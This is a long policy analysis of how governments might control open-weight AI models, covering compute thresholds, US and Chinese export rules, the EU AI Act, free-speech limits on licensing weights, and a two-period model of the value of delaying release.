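Gupta and Reddie think American policy has confused how much computing power a model needs with what it can do. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was made for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. No practical computing threshold would cover a model like this, though thresholds do cover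 very large models with no particular use as weapons.

Advocates of chip controls largely concede the point about small models. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments would probably need other approaches for specialised military AI. A threshold is easier to defend as a way of deciding which models to test first. A model that recognises ships does one thing, but a large general model may help with hacking, biology and much else, and its developer may not know which until it has been tested. Gupta and Reddie would regulate systems by their demonstrated capabilities, using regularly updated tests. But nobody could run such tests on every model, so a regulator needs a simple way to choose among them. Computing power is one, as long as nobody assumes that every model below the threshold is safe.

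Another problem, Ball argues, is that the technology changes faster than the threshold. Many thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, though these were among the most capable in the world, because developers had improved them mainly through further training after the first large run. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, including some that can't afford to comply. Ball would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, including all their models and safety practices.

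For a model like DeepSeek's R1, that would work better than a computing threshold, provided the regulator had authority over the company. It would do little about open-weight models after release, because the person who removes a model's safeguards usually doesn't work for the company that trained it. Regulators would also still have to decide which companies to cover, and spending on computing is one of the more obvious criteria.

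Politics may be the larger weakness. Gupta and Reddie argue that the US government never defined the harm it was trying to prevent, so it had no standard for judging changes to the rules. The limit on chips for China became negotiable, and the government traded part of it for a share of Nvidia's revenue. A rule based on tested abilities could be traded away too, but critics of the deal could at least cite the test results. Chatham House complains that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan around a policy that keeps changing. It still wants thresholds on training, alongside limits on how people use models and checks on who accesses them through the cloud, because evading all three is harder than evading one.

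Chip limits also hurt countries that threaten nobody. Gomes cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries had centres with AI chips. For the rest, downloading a model is often the only affordable way to have one they control. Restricting both chips and open weights would leave them dependent on foreign companies.

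### What publishing weights does to chip limits

Publishing a model's weights gives the model to people who could not have obtained the chips to train it. In the examples above, a country or company without access to thousands of chips would need only six to load a finished model, and a few dozen to fine-tune it. If a chip limit was meant to deny them that model's abilities, the release largely defeats it. This is true whether the developer is American or Chinese. People in Iran or North Korea, which face much tighter limits than China does, can use a model that DeepSeek trains despite American export limits.

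Releasing a model's weights doesn't increase the supply of chips, so a government can still limit who trains the next model or set requirements for training it. These controls matter most if the next model would be the first to give real help with a biological weapon.

Chip limits also affect how much anyone can do with a large public model. Kimi K3 usually failed in the July hacking tests, but an attacker with a hundred servers can make a hundred times as many attempts in a day as an attacker with one. Sellers, cloud companies and governments can influence how many servers an attacker has, though this helps little against someone who needs only one good answer.

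A mistaken sale of chips is easier to correct than a mistaken release of weights. A government that regrets selling chips to a rival can stop the next shipment, as Congress may soon do with Blackwell chips. It can't easily recover the chips already delivered, but those can't be copied as weights can, and within several years they will wear out or cost too much to run compared with newer ones.

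## Licences and export rules for future releases

Chip limits affect who can train a model. Once a model is trained, a government that wants to control it has to act before the developer uploads the weights, while they are still on one company's servers. Even after thousands of open releases, a government can stop the next one, provided the developer is within its reach and the law lets it act.

United States law mostly doesn't restrict future releases of open model weights. Export rules exclude technology that is already public, and Congress has not required developers to get permission before publishing a model. If it did, the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit officials' power to refuse permission.

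### The published exclusion

American export rules cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, but they leave out anything "published". Technology counts as published once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. The exclusion exists because requiring a licence to export a textbook that any embassy can buy would achieve nothing, and because scientists would otherwise need permission to discuss ordinary research with foreign colleagues.

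If only one company has a model's weights, the exclusion for published weights lets it avoid a licence requirement by publishing them. Suppose a developer needs a licence to send the weights to a single customer in India. If it posts them on Hugging Face instead, it needs no licence, even though that customer and people in every country the rule was supposed to keep out can then download them. The weights can't be recalled after the upload, and officials who object the next day may find that nobody has broken a rule.

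The government could narrow the exclusion for published material, as it did for encryption. When encryption moved to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, the new regulations kept encryption software under control even after someone had posted it on the internet, although they exempted printed books. The government dropped most of that restriction when it loosened encryption controls in January 2000. The Commerce Department could adopt a similar rule for model weights, requiring a licence to post them.

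### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 set chip quotas and introduced the first US export control on model weights. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports that the rule made exceptions for US allies and gave companies 120 days to comply.

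Published weights were exempt regardless of size. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because foreigners could already download something stronger. Open models were still some way below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama model at the time had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb.

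Gomes objects that the rule covered only a narrow class of models and left out most open development. Because the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, any developer in the world could have lifted the American control on a closed model by publishing a stronger open one. At the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for 2026, a typical leading closed model would have stayed under control for about that long.

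The rule never faced that test, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework and told officials not to enforce it. The administration objected that the framework burdened American companies and offended countries that would have faced quotas, but both objections were mainly about chips. It dropped the rule on weights along with the rest, so the decision provides very little evidence about whether a control on closed weights would work.

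### The order of June 2026

Thirteen months later the same department used export law against a hosted service. Anthropic received the letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on 12 June 2026. According to Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), it covered the company's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. It covered employees because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. FDD, a Washington think tank, attributes the order to the hacking capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

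This use of the rules was new because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. For years the department had generally advised that letting foreign customers use software on an American server was not an export. Khawam therefore asks what legal basis there was for treating access to a hosted model as one.

The government allowed access to the models to resume in stages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Mythos had returned for "more than 100 American institutions" while Fable remained unavailable. He called the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". The administration lifted the controls altogether nearly three weeks after the letter, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

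Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. An essay in Lawfare argues against such controls more broadly, on the grounds that the United States cannot stay ahead by reserving its best models for itself. But foreign competition was probably not the most important factor in June, because three weeks is too short for customers to switch to foreign providers in large numbers, and Anthropic's American customers had lost the service too. The government also gained something, since Anthropic restored the service with more safeguards than before. The restriction worked roughly like a licensing requirement, except that nobody had written down beforehand what an applicant had to show.

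A developer of open weights could not have made the same deal, because it would have had no service to restore. The exclusion for published material would also have left nothing to license. American export law therefore put a heavier burden on a company that kept its weights private than it would have put on one that published them. If the government issues more orders like this one, some developers may consider that difference when deciding whether to release their weights.

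### China's Announcement No. 48

Beijing's draft rules do almost the opposite, applying to transfers of the technology itself but not to hosted services. Chinese regulators had considered going much further. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that they consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) about limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights, while still letting them use the models as a service.

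On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft, Announcement No. 48, that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, and the others include some in biomedicine and solar panels. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The catalogue is much older than the draft. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation, includes battery-making technologies that Beijing added in summer 2025.

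Under the draft, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Companies also could not export a model trained on China's "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", whatever its size (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

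Rong works out what this means for four Chinese models:

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Public | Over the size limit, but published weights are excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Open version is public | Same, for the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Public | In the top ten, but excluded as published |
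| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Closed | Restricted |

The three tests would age differently. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach the compute test's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 11 times as many as in the earlier example of a run just under the EU's threshold. The compute test will cover fewer models as training gets more efficient. The size limit is easy to check, but developers can easily avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. Only the top-ten test adjusts automatically as the field advances, but a developer may not know where its model ranks until people have used it, and the result depends on whose ranking officials accept.

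Officials seem aware that fixed numbers go out of date. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, cites two lawyers who took part in the consultations as saying that the AI thresholds kept changing between drafts as the industry advanced. In answers published by CCTV News (2026), the ministry's spokesperson promised to take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced.

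### How China treats an open release

China's draft also excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. Unlike the American rule of 2025, it distinguishes between what is already public and what a company is about to make public. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would still need a licence, but would get it automatically. The spokesperson, quoted by the state news agency Xinhua (2026), said the aim was to let a company export more or less as soon as it reports. An ordinary Chinese licence for restricted technology can take 45 working days, over two rounds of review.

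The spokesperson said the test for everything else was whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would therefore need a licence. Installing it on the developer's own cloud abroad could qualify for an automatic licence, because the developer keeps more control there. Lightweight versions that run on a user's device would not need a licence.

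Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they export anything on the list. This applies to sales of technology, licences for its use abroad and changes that put a company under foreign ownership, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October. On the form, they give the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These details suit a sale to a foreign company better than a public download, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. DeepSeek and MiniMax have nevertheless completed registration for open releases, according to the same state-affiliated account.

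The comment period closed on 15 November, but the draft's thresholds remain proposals until the ministries bring the revised catalogue into force. This gives developers a small reason to publish weights sooner, because the catalogue will not cover weights that are already public when it takes effect.

A licence that officials always grant may not restrict anybody. At present, its main effect is that the government learns what companies are about to publish. But because a Chinese developer needs a licence before it releases a restricted model, Beijing could later replace automatic approval with a real review without inventing a new system. A model trained on core data would be on the banned list, and an automatic licence presumably would not permit its release. The United States has no equivalent, so it would have to create the licence requirement and the review together.

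The Chinese government has also shown that it will block a transfer it cares enough about. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong recounts that Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks. They ordered the parties to cancel the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. A government can undo a company sale eight months after it is announced, but if Manus had published its technology instead, the April order would have come too late to keep others from copying it.

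### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act does not require a licence before release, but it imposes duties on developers who release models and relaxes some of them for open models. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A developer that uses a restrictive licence, like the one on Meta's Llama models, would probably not qualify.

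The EU AI Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack, whether or not the weights are public. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. These duties apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, including a Chinese company that publishes from Beijing.

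Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce all this from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though a recall cannot remove private copies of an open model. Özcan and colleagues argue that existing frameworks are not equipped for the risks of such models.

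The Act can still affect the next release, because the prospect of a large fine gives a developer a reason to test before it publishes. That reason is strong for a company with a lot of European revenue, like Meta, and weak for a foreign laboratory with none. A licence would at least let officials see the test results before the developer uploads the weights. Under the EU's system, officials may see the results early, but the developer can publish without waiting for their response.

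### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models "at the right chokepoints". American rules already cover two obvious candidates, chips and rented computing, and unreleased weights are another. The US government could bring back something like ECCN 4E091 and add an exception to the exclusion for published material, so that developers would need permission to post the most capable models as well as to sell them.

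An essay in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about misuse at home. The second objection is correct, because an American who downloads an American model and uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio has not exported anything. A domestic licence for release would cover that case too, but it would restrict what Americans may publish, which is where the First Amendment is strongest.

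Washington also cannot license what Moonshot AI publishes in China. American officials have instead discussed sanctions and making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Sanctions have a gap similar to the published exclusion, because the main statute behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let a president block the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 courts relied partly on that clause to stop President Trump's first orders against TikTok. It is unclear whether the clause covers model weights.

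Foreign supply also weakens the case for restricting American developers. A second essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work probably would not slow China and would redirect the world's users towards Chinese models. This is convincing for an American model that is no better than Kimi K3, but less so for one well ahead of every public model, because refusing a licence could still delay public access to its capabilities by a few months. The argument also assumes that Beijing will keep approving releases automatically. It may, but it is worried about hacking tools and now has the means to withhold approval.

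### What the encryption cases decided

American courts have considered once before, in the three lawsuits over encryption exports, whether the government could require people to get a licence before publishing a computer file. A requirement to get official permission before speaking is called a prior restraint, and American judges distrust it more than almost any other limit on speech. The government argued that encryption software was a device and that the licences regulated what the device did.

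Phil Karn, an engineer, was contesting the State Department's refusal to allow the export of a disk containing a cryptography textbook's source code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website.

| Case | Main ruling | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
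| Karn | A trial judge in Washington held in 1996 that even if source code is speech, the government could restrict the disk because of what the code did | An appeal court sent the case back in 1997 after encryption changed lists, and the 2000 regulations ended the dispute |
| Bernstein | Two of three appeal judges in San Francisco held in May 1999 that the licensing of source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint | The court withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case, never did so, and a trial judge dismissed what was left in 2003 |
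| Junger | Appeal judges in Cincinnati held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does | The opinion still stands, but no court went on to decide whether the export rules were lawful |

*Bernstein* is the most favourable of the three cases for publishers, but it is not binding, because the court withdrew it. The decision was also narrower than people suggest when they cite it as having established that code is speech. The two judges in the majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and said they were not deciding about all software. They objected especially to the licensing procedure, which had no firm deadline for cases that reached the president and no court review. The third judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer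 do something.

*Junger* is the precedent that still stands. It applies intermediate scrutiny to source code, which means a restriction is upheld if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden speech much more than necessary. In 2001 an appeal court in New York applied a similar test to a program that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law forcing TikTok's sale or closure, used intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law on national security grounds. A content-neutral rule with a serious security reason therefore has a decent chance of being upheld in an American court.

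### Are weights speech?

Weights look less like speech than source code does because, as Rozenshtein points out, they mainly instruct machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This argument is strong under the reasoning in *Bernstein*. Researchers study weights to learn how a model works, but they need special software, and the developer is rarely trying to communicate with them.

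An essay in Lawfare takes nearly the opposite position. It calls language models "models of expressive activity", made out of speech in order to produce speech, and argues that they have a claim to the law's strongest protection. That protection is strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The essay concedes that this claim is contestable and that AI systems could still be regulated.

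Others reply that a model's outputs are not anybody's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. The essay doesn't claim that weights have no First Amendment protection.

Whether a licence refusal survives a free-speech challenge may depend heavily on the government's reason for it. *Junger* suggests that officials may refuse a licence because a model can break into computer networks by itself, since that reason concerns what the model does. If they refuse because the model can explain how to make a virus, the danger lies in what people would read, and a judge may see the refusal as a rule against information. The government would have a compelling interest in either case, but the biological risk may be harder to regulate under free-speech law,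 even though the harm would be harder to repair afterwards.

### A licence that could survive review

A licence with the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends would be lawful even if judges later decided that weights were speech. If they decided that weights were not speech, the protections would have inconvenienced the government somewhat.

The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in 1965, in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a case about a state board that approved films. The Court required the board to decide within a short fixed time. To stop a film, the board had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The judges in *Bernstein* found that the encryption rules did not meet this standard. The June 2026 order would probably fail it too, since Anthropic got a letter with no published criteria, though the order concerned access to a service, not publication.

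A release licence modelled on *Freedman* might cover only systems that reached a defined level in tests for hacking or biology. Officials would have, say, 30 days to approve the release or ask a judge to block it. Mark and Scher point to American systems that a licence could borrow from, including aircraft certification, the staged approval of medicines and the prevention of nuclear accidents. Staged approval seems the best fit, because a developer can earn money from a model as a hosted service while officials examine whether the weights are safe to publish.

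The difficulty is deciding what should happen if the agency misses its deadline. In free-speech law, if a censor misses its deadline, the film can be shown. This is harmless for a film, because most films do no damage and a court can still punish the distributor later. If the same rule applied to models, a missed deadline would allow the weights to be released, and the release could not be undone. Short deadlines also suit films better than models. Anyone can watch a film in two hours, but OpenAI had to retrain gpt-oss to find out what an attacker could make it do, and no agency could do that for every applicant in a month.

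A legislature could ease this by requiring the developer to do the testing and submit the results with its application, so that the time limit started only when the evidence was complete. Courts would probably accept some version of this requirement, as long as officials could not keep asking for more evidence. Testing would be expensive for a university or a small company, which is a reason to set the threshold high. MacCarthy also places the burden on developers, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

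### Limits from diffusion and limits from law

The obstacles to controlling future releases have different causes, and governments can remove some of them.

| Obstacle | Cause | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of earlier models | Diffusion | Nobody |
| Equivalent open models from abroad | Diffusion, and foreign governments' choices | The foreign government, for future models only |
| The published exclusion, for weights not yet released | American regulations | The Commerce Department |
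| No duty to seek permission before release | Absence of a statute | Congress |
| Automatic approval of open releases in China | Chinese policy | China's commerce and science ministries |
| Free-speech limits on a licence | The Constitution | In practice nobody, but a careful licence could satisfy them |

Most of the obstacles to stopping the next American release are legal. The 2025 rule exempted published weights because its drafters chose to, and China's draft shows that a government can exempt old releases while requiring a licence for new ones.

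But the spread of open weights makes the legal obstacles harder to overcome. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that a restriction would reduce a danger. It could make that case for a model far more capable than anything public. If the model only matched weights already on Hugging Face, the developer's lawyers would argue that the licence protects no one. The 2025 rule left out weaker closed models for the same reason. Each more capable open release raises the level of ability a model must exceed before a court or a sceptical legislature will think a licence worth having.

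## What is lost by waiting to regulate

Under the Collingridge dilemma, a government that waits to learn which open-weight models are dangerous also lets more of them spread. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, and their usual advice is to delay an irreversible step while there is still something to learn. Here the irreversible step is releasing the weights, which developers continue to do while the government waits. The economists' argument therefore supports delaying releases much more than it supports delaying regulation.

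### The value of putting off an irreversible step

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes when to build on wild land whose future value is unknown. An owner who builds now cannot undo the mistake if the land turns out to be precious, while an owner who waits can still build if it turns out to be ordinary, and loses only the income from the meantime. New information is therefore useful only to the owner who waits. A comparison of average costs and benefits that ignores this makes building now look better than it is, even to someone who does not mind taking risks. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument, also in 1974.

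Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates it to a later theory of business investment, in which a company may sensibly delay building a factory that already looks profitable.

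### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must either publish its weights now or hold them back for one period. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

- Open weights bring benefits worth B in each of two periods.
- With probability p the model is dangerous, and publishing it causes harm H. Nobody can tell until the first period is over.
- If the developer holds back, a rival may publish an equal model in the second period anyway. The probability of this is q.

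Publishing now is worth 2B − pH. Holding back brings nothing in the first period. In the second, a rival's release is worth B − pH on average. If no rival publishes, the developer by then knows whether the model is dangerous and releases it only if it is safe, which is worth (1 − p)B on average. Holding back is therefore worth

q(B − pH) + (1 − q)(1 − p)B

and it beats publishing now when

(1 − q)pH > B(1 + (1 − q)p)

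The left side is the average harm that holding back prevents, which is zero if a rival publishes. The right side is the benefit lost by holding back, which is one period's worth for certain and a second period's worth if the model proves dangerous and stays unpublished.

Let p be 0.1, H be 100 and B be 5. Publishing now is then worth 10 − 10 = 0. Holding back is worth 4.5 if no rival will publish (q = 0), but −0.25 if there is an even chance that one will (q = 0.5). Holding back is better than publishing now only when q is below about 0.47.

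The 4.5 comes entirely from learning. A developer who waited but learned nothing could either publish in the second period, for an average of 5 − 10 = −5, or never publish, for 0. Neither is better than publishing at once.

The decision depends heavily on the size of the possible harm, H. If H were 1,000 and the probability of danger were still 10 per cent, holding back would be the better choice until the chance of a rival's release reached about 95 per cent. "Somebody else will publish it anyway" is therefore a good argument for releasing a model that might do moderate harm, but a poor one if the model might help start a pandemic, unless the rival is almost certain to publish.

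### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is anything that defenders do during the delay. Suppose they use the first period to halve the harm that a dangerous model could do in the second:

| Chance that a rival publishes (q) | Value of holding back, no new defences | Value of holding back, harm halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | −2.6 | 1.1 |
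| 1 | −5 | 0 |

Publishing now has a value of 0 in every row. With the defences, holding back is at least as good as publishing now, even if a rival is certain to publish. The case for delay therefore depends as much on how people use the time as on whether the secret lasts.

The example also assumes that the developer learns about the danger without publishing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about land, where information arrived with time whatever the owner did. This is partly true for AI, because a developer can test the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and can learn from customers by hosting it. But outsiders with the weights find uses and flaws that nobody had thought to test for, and some of that knowledge comes only from release. Hosting also reduces what is lost by waiting, because B should then include only what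 open weights add to a hosted service.

Finally, q depends partly on the decisions it is supposed to guide. Suppose two developers have equal models and each thinks there is an even chance that the other will publish. For each, holding back is worth 0.25 less than publishing, so both publish. A rule requiring both to hold back would reduce q to zero, and holding back would then be worth 4.5 more than publishing. Developers also receive much of the benefit of a release, such as customers and reputation, while strangers suffer most of the harm. Publishing can therefore be rational for a developer even when everyone else would be better off if it waited, and a government that has put off regulating can do little about it.

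### How soon would a rival publish?

The best evidence on q is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated this lag in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

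The institute trusts the network result less, because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Other measurements vary:

| What was compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
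| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| NIST, DeepSeek V4 across five fields, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The hacking figure for October comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the figure for DeepSeek V4 from a NIST centre that tests AI. As the last two rows show, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models looked several months closer to closed ones on tests with public questions. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Their results suggest that the shortest estimates are a little too short.

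An average lag may also hide a sudden jump. AISI saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026. It warns that its figures do not predict when open models will make similar gains. In a joint British and American test that summer, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but came well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. NIST reports wide uncertainty in its score for Kimi K3, which is based on one set of 41 tasks.

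None of these lags is the same as q. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open release, distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular group needs to find a substitute. A state intelligence agency may not need to wait for an open model, since it can steal a closed one or misuse a hosted service. A small hospital may wait much longer than the lag because it has to find the money and someone to install the software. The same lag can therefore delay defenders more than attackers.

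Still, the lag gives a rough idea of how q changes with time. If a developer held back the weights of a leading closed model for a three-month safety review, the review would usually end before an open-weight model caught up. If the developer held them back for a year, an open-weight model would almost certainly catch up in that time.

If an open-weight developer like Moonshot withholds a model, the public waits only until another company publishes one as good, so the lag behind closed models is the wrong measure of the delay. In October, less than three months after Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking. The British and American testers had used a different test, and GLM-5.3 might have taken longer if Z.AI had not been able to study Kimi K3. Even so, withholding Kimi K3 would probably have delayed public access to that level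 of hacking ability by months at most.

Chinese policy could change this quickly, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the most powerful of these are unlikely to stay downloadable. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to let companies release basic models freely, review advanced ones and keep the most sensitive inside China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and the automatic licences in the government's October draft do not settle this. If Beijing held back China's best models, q would fall and American restrictions would achieve more than they can now.

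### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes rules for whichever models are currently the most advanced from rules for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. The most advanced models get more expensive to train each year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that make them. But the cost of matching any fixed ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone who owned a field, and would still miss some bombs.

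Toner concludes that governments should use the months before such abilities spread to prepare, rather than keep trying to hold them out of circulation for good. Operators of power grids and water systems could learn what attacks to expect, and software companies could build the strongest closed models into defensive products. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as illustrations and leaves the actual list to specialists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier argued for a similar approach because controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more developers can build it.

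Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new ability private for longer, and testers can lengthen it by recognising earlier that the ability is coming. Toner supports both, and so favours a temporary delay in open release but rejects a permanent ban. AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

A buffer of four to seven months is very short. A software company can fix a flaw and send out an update in days, but many hospitals and utilities run old equipment that they replace over many years. Websites were still accepting the weak encryption of the 1990s fifteen years after the American government lifted the rules behind it. Toner concedes that a buffer may prove too short, that a new technique could suddenly make models already released much better at hacking, and that several threats might arrive at once. If an open-weight model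 were the first to reach a dangerous ability, there would be no buffer.

Governments may also fail to use the time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls present efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, attributes this to the difficulty of preparing a country, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan would still invest in resilience. They argue that if restriction is the main defence, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could defeat it, and the lack of preparation would make the damage worse.

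They also think defenders can cope with more than pessimists expect. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because a company can examine its own systems more closely than an outsider can. That record is encouraging for hacking, but for biology they rely on the steps a model can't carry out for an attacker, such as obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. Governments can monitor those steps whichever model the attacker uses, but few have tried to do so thoroughly.

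R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether restricting one company's model controls the capability itself or only determines who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere. In many cases, it probably only determines who has easy access. But that was also most of what the encryption limits achieved, and it is enough to make a buffer useful for a few months.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

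While a government considers what to do, businesses start to rely on open-weight models and defend them, as happened within days in July 2026. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July as a hosted model and said it would publish the weights on the 27th. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that within a day the model had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for building web pages, the first Chinese model to do so. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

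The Trump administration responded on 21 July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", meaning the distillation of American ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The White House accusation against Moonshot followed a day later. Some officials reportedly also wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot still uploaded the full weights on 27 July, as planned.

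American industry organised just as fast. On 22 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Two days later Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that more than 230 others later signed. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the French developer Mistral and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them.

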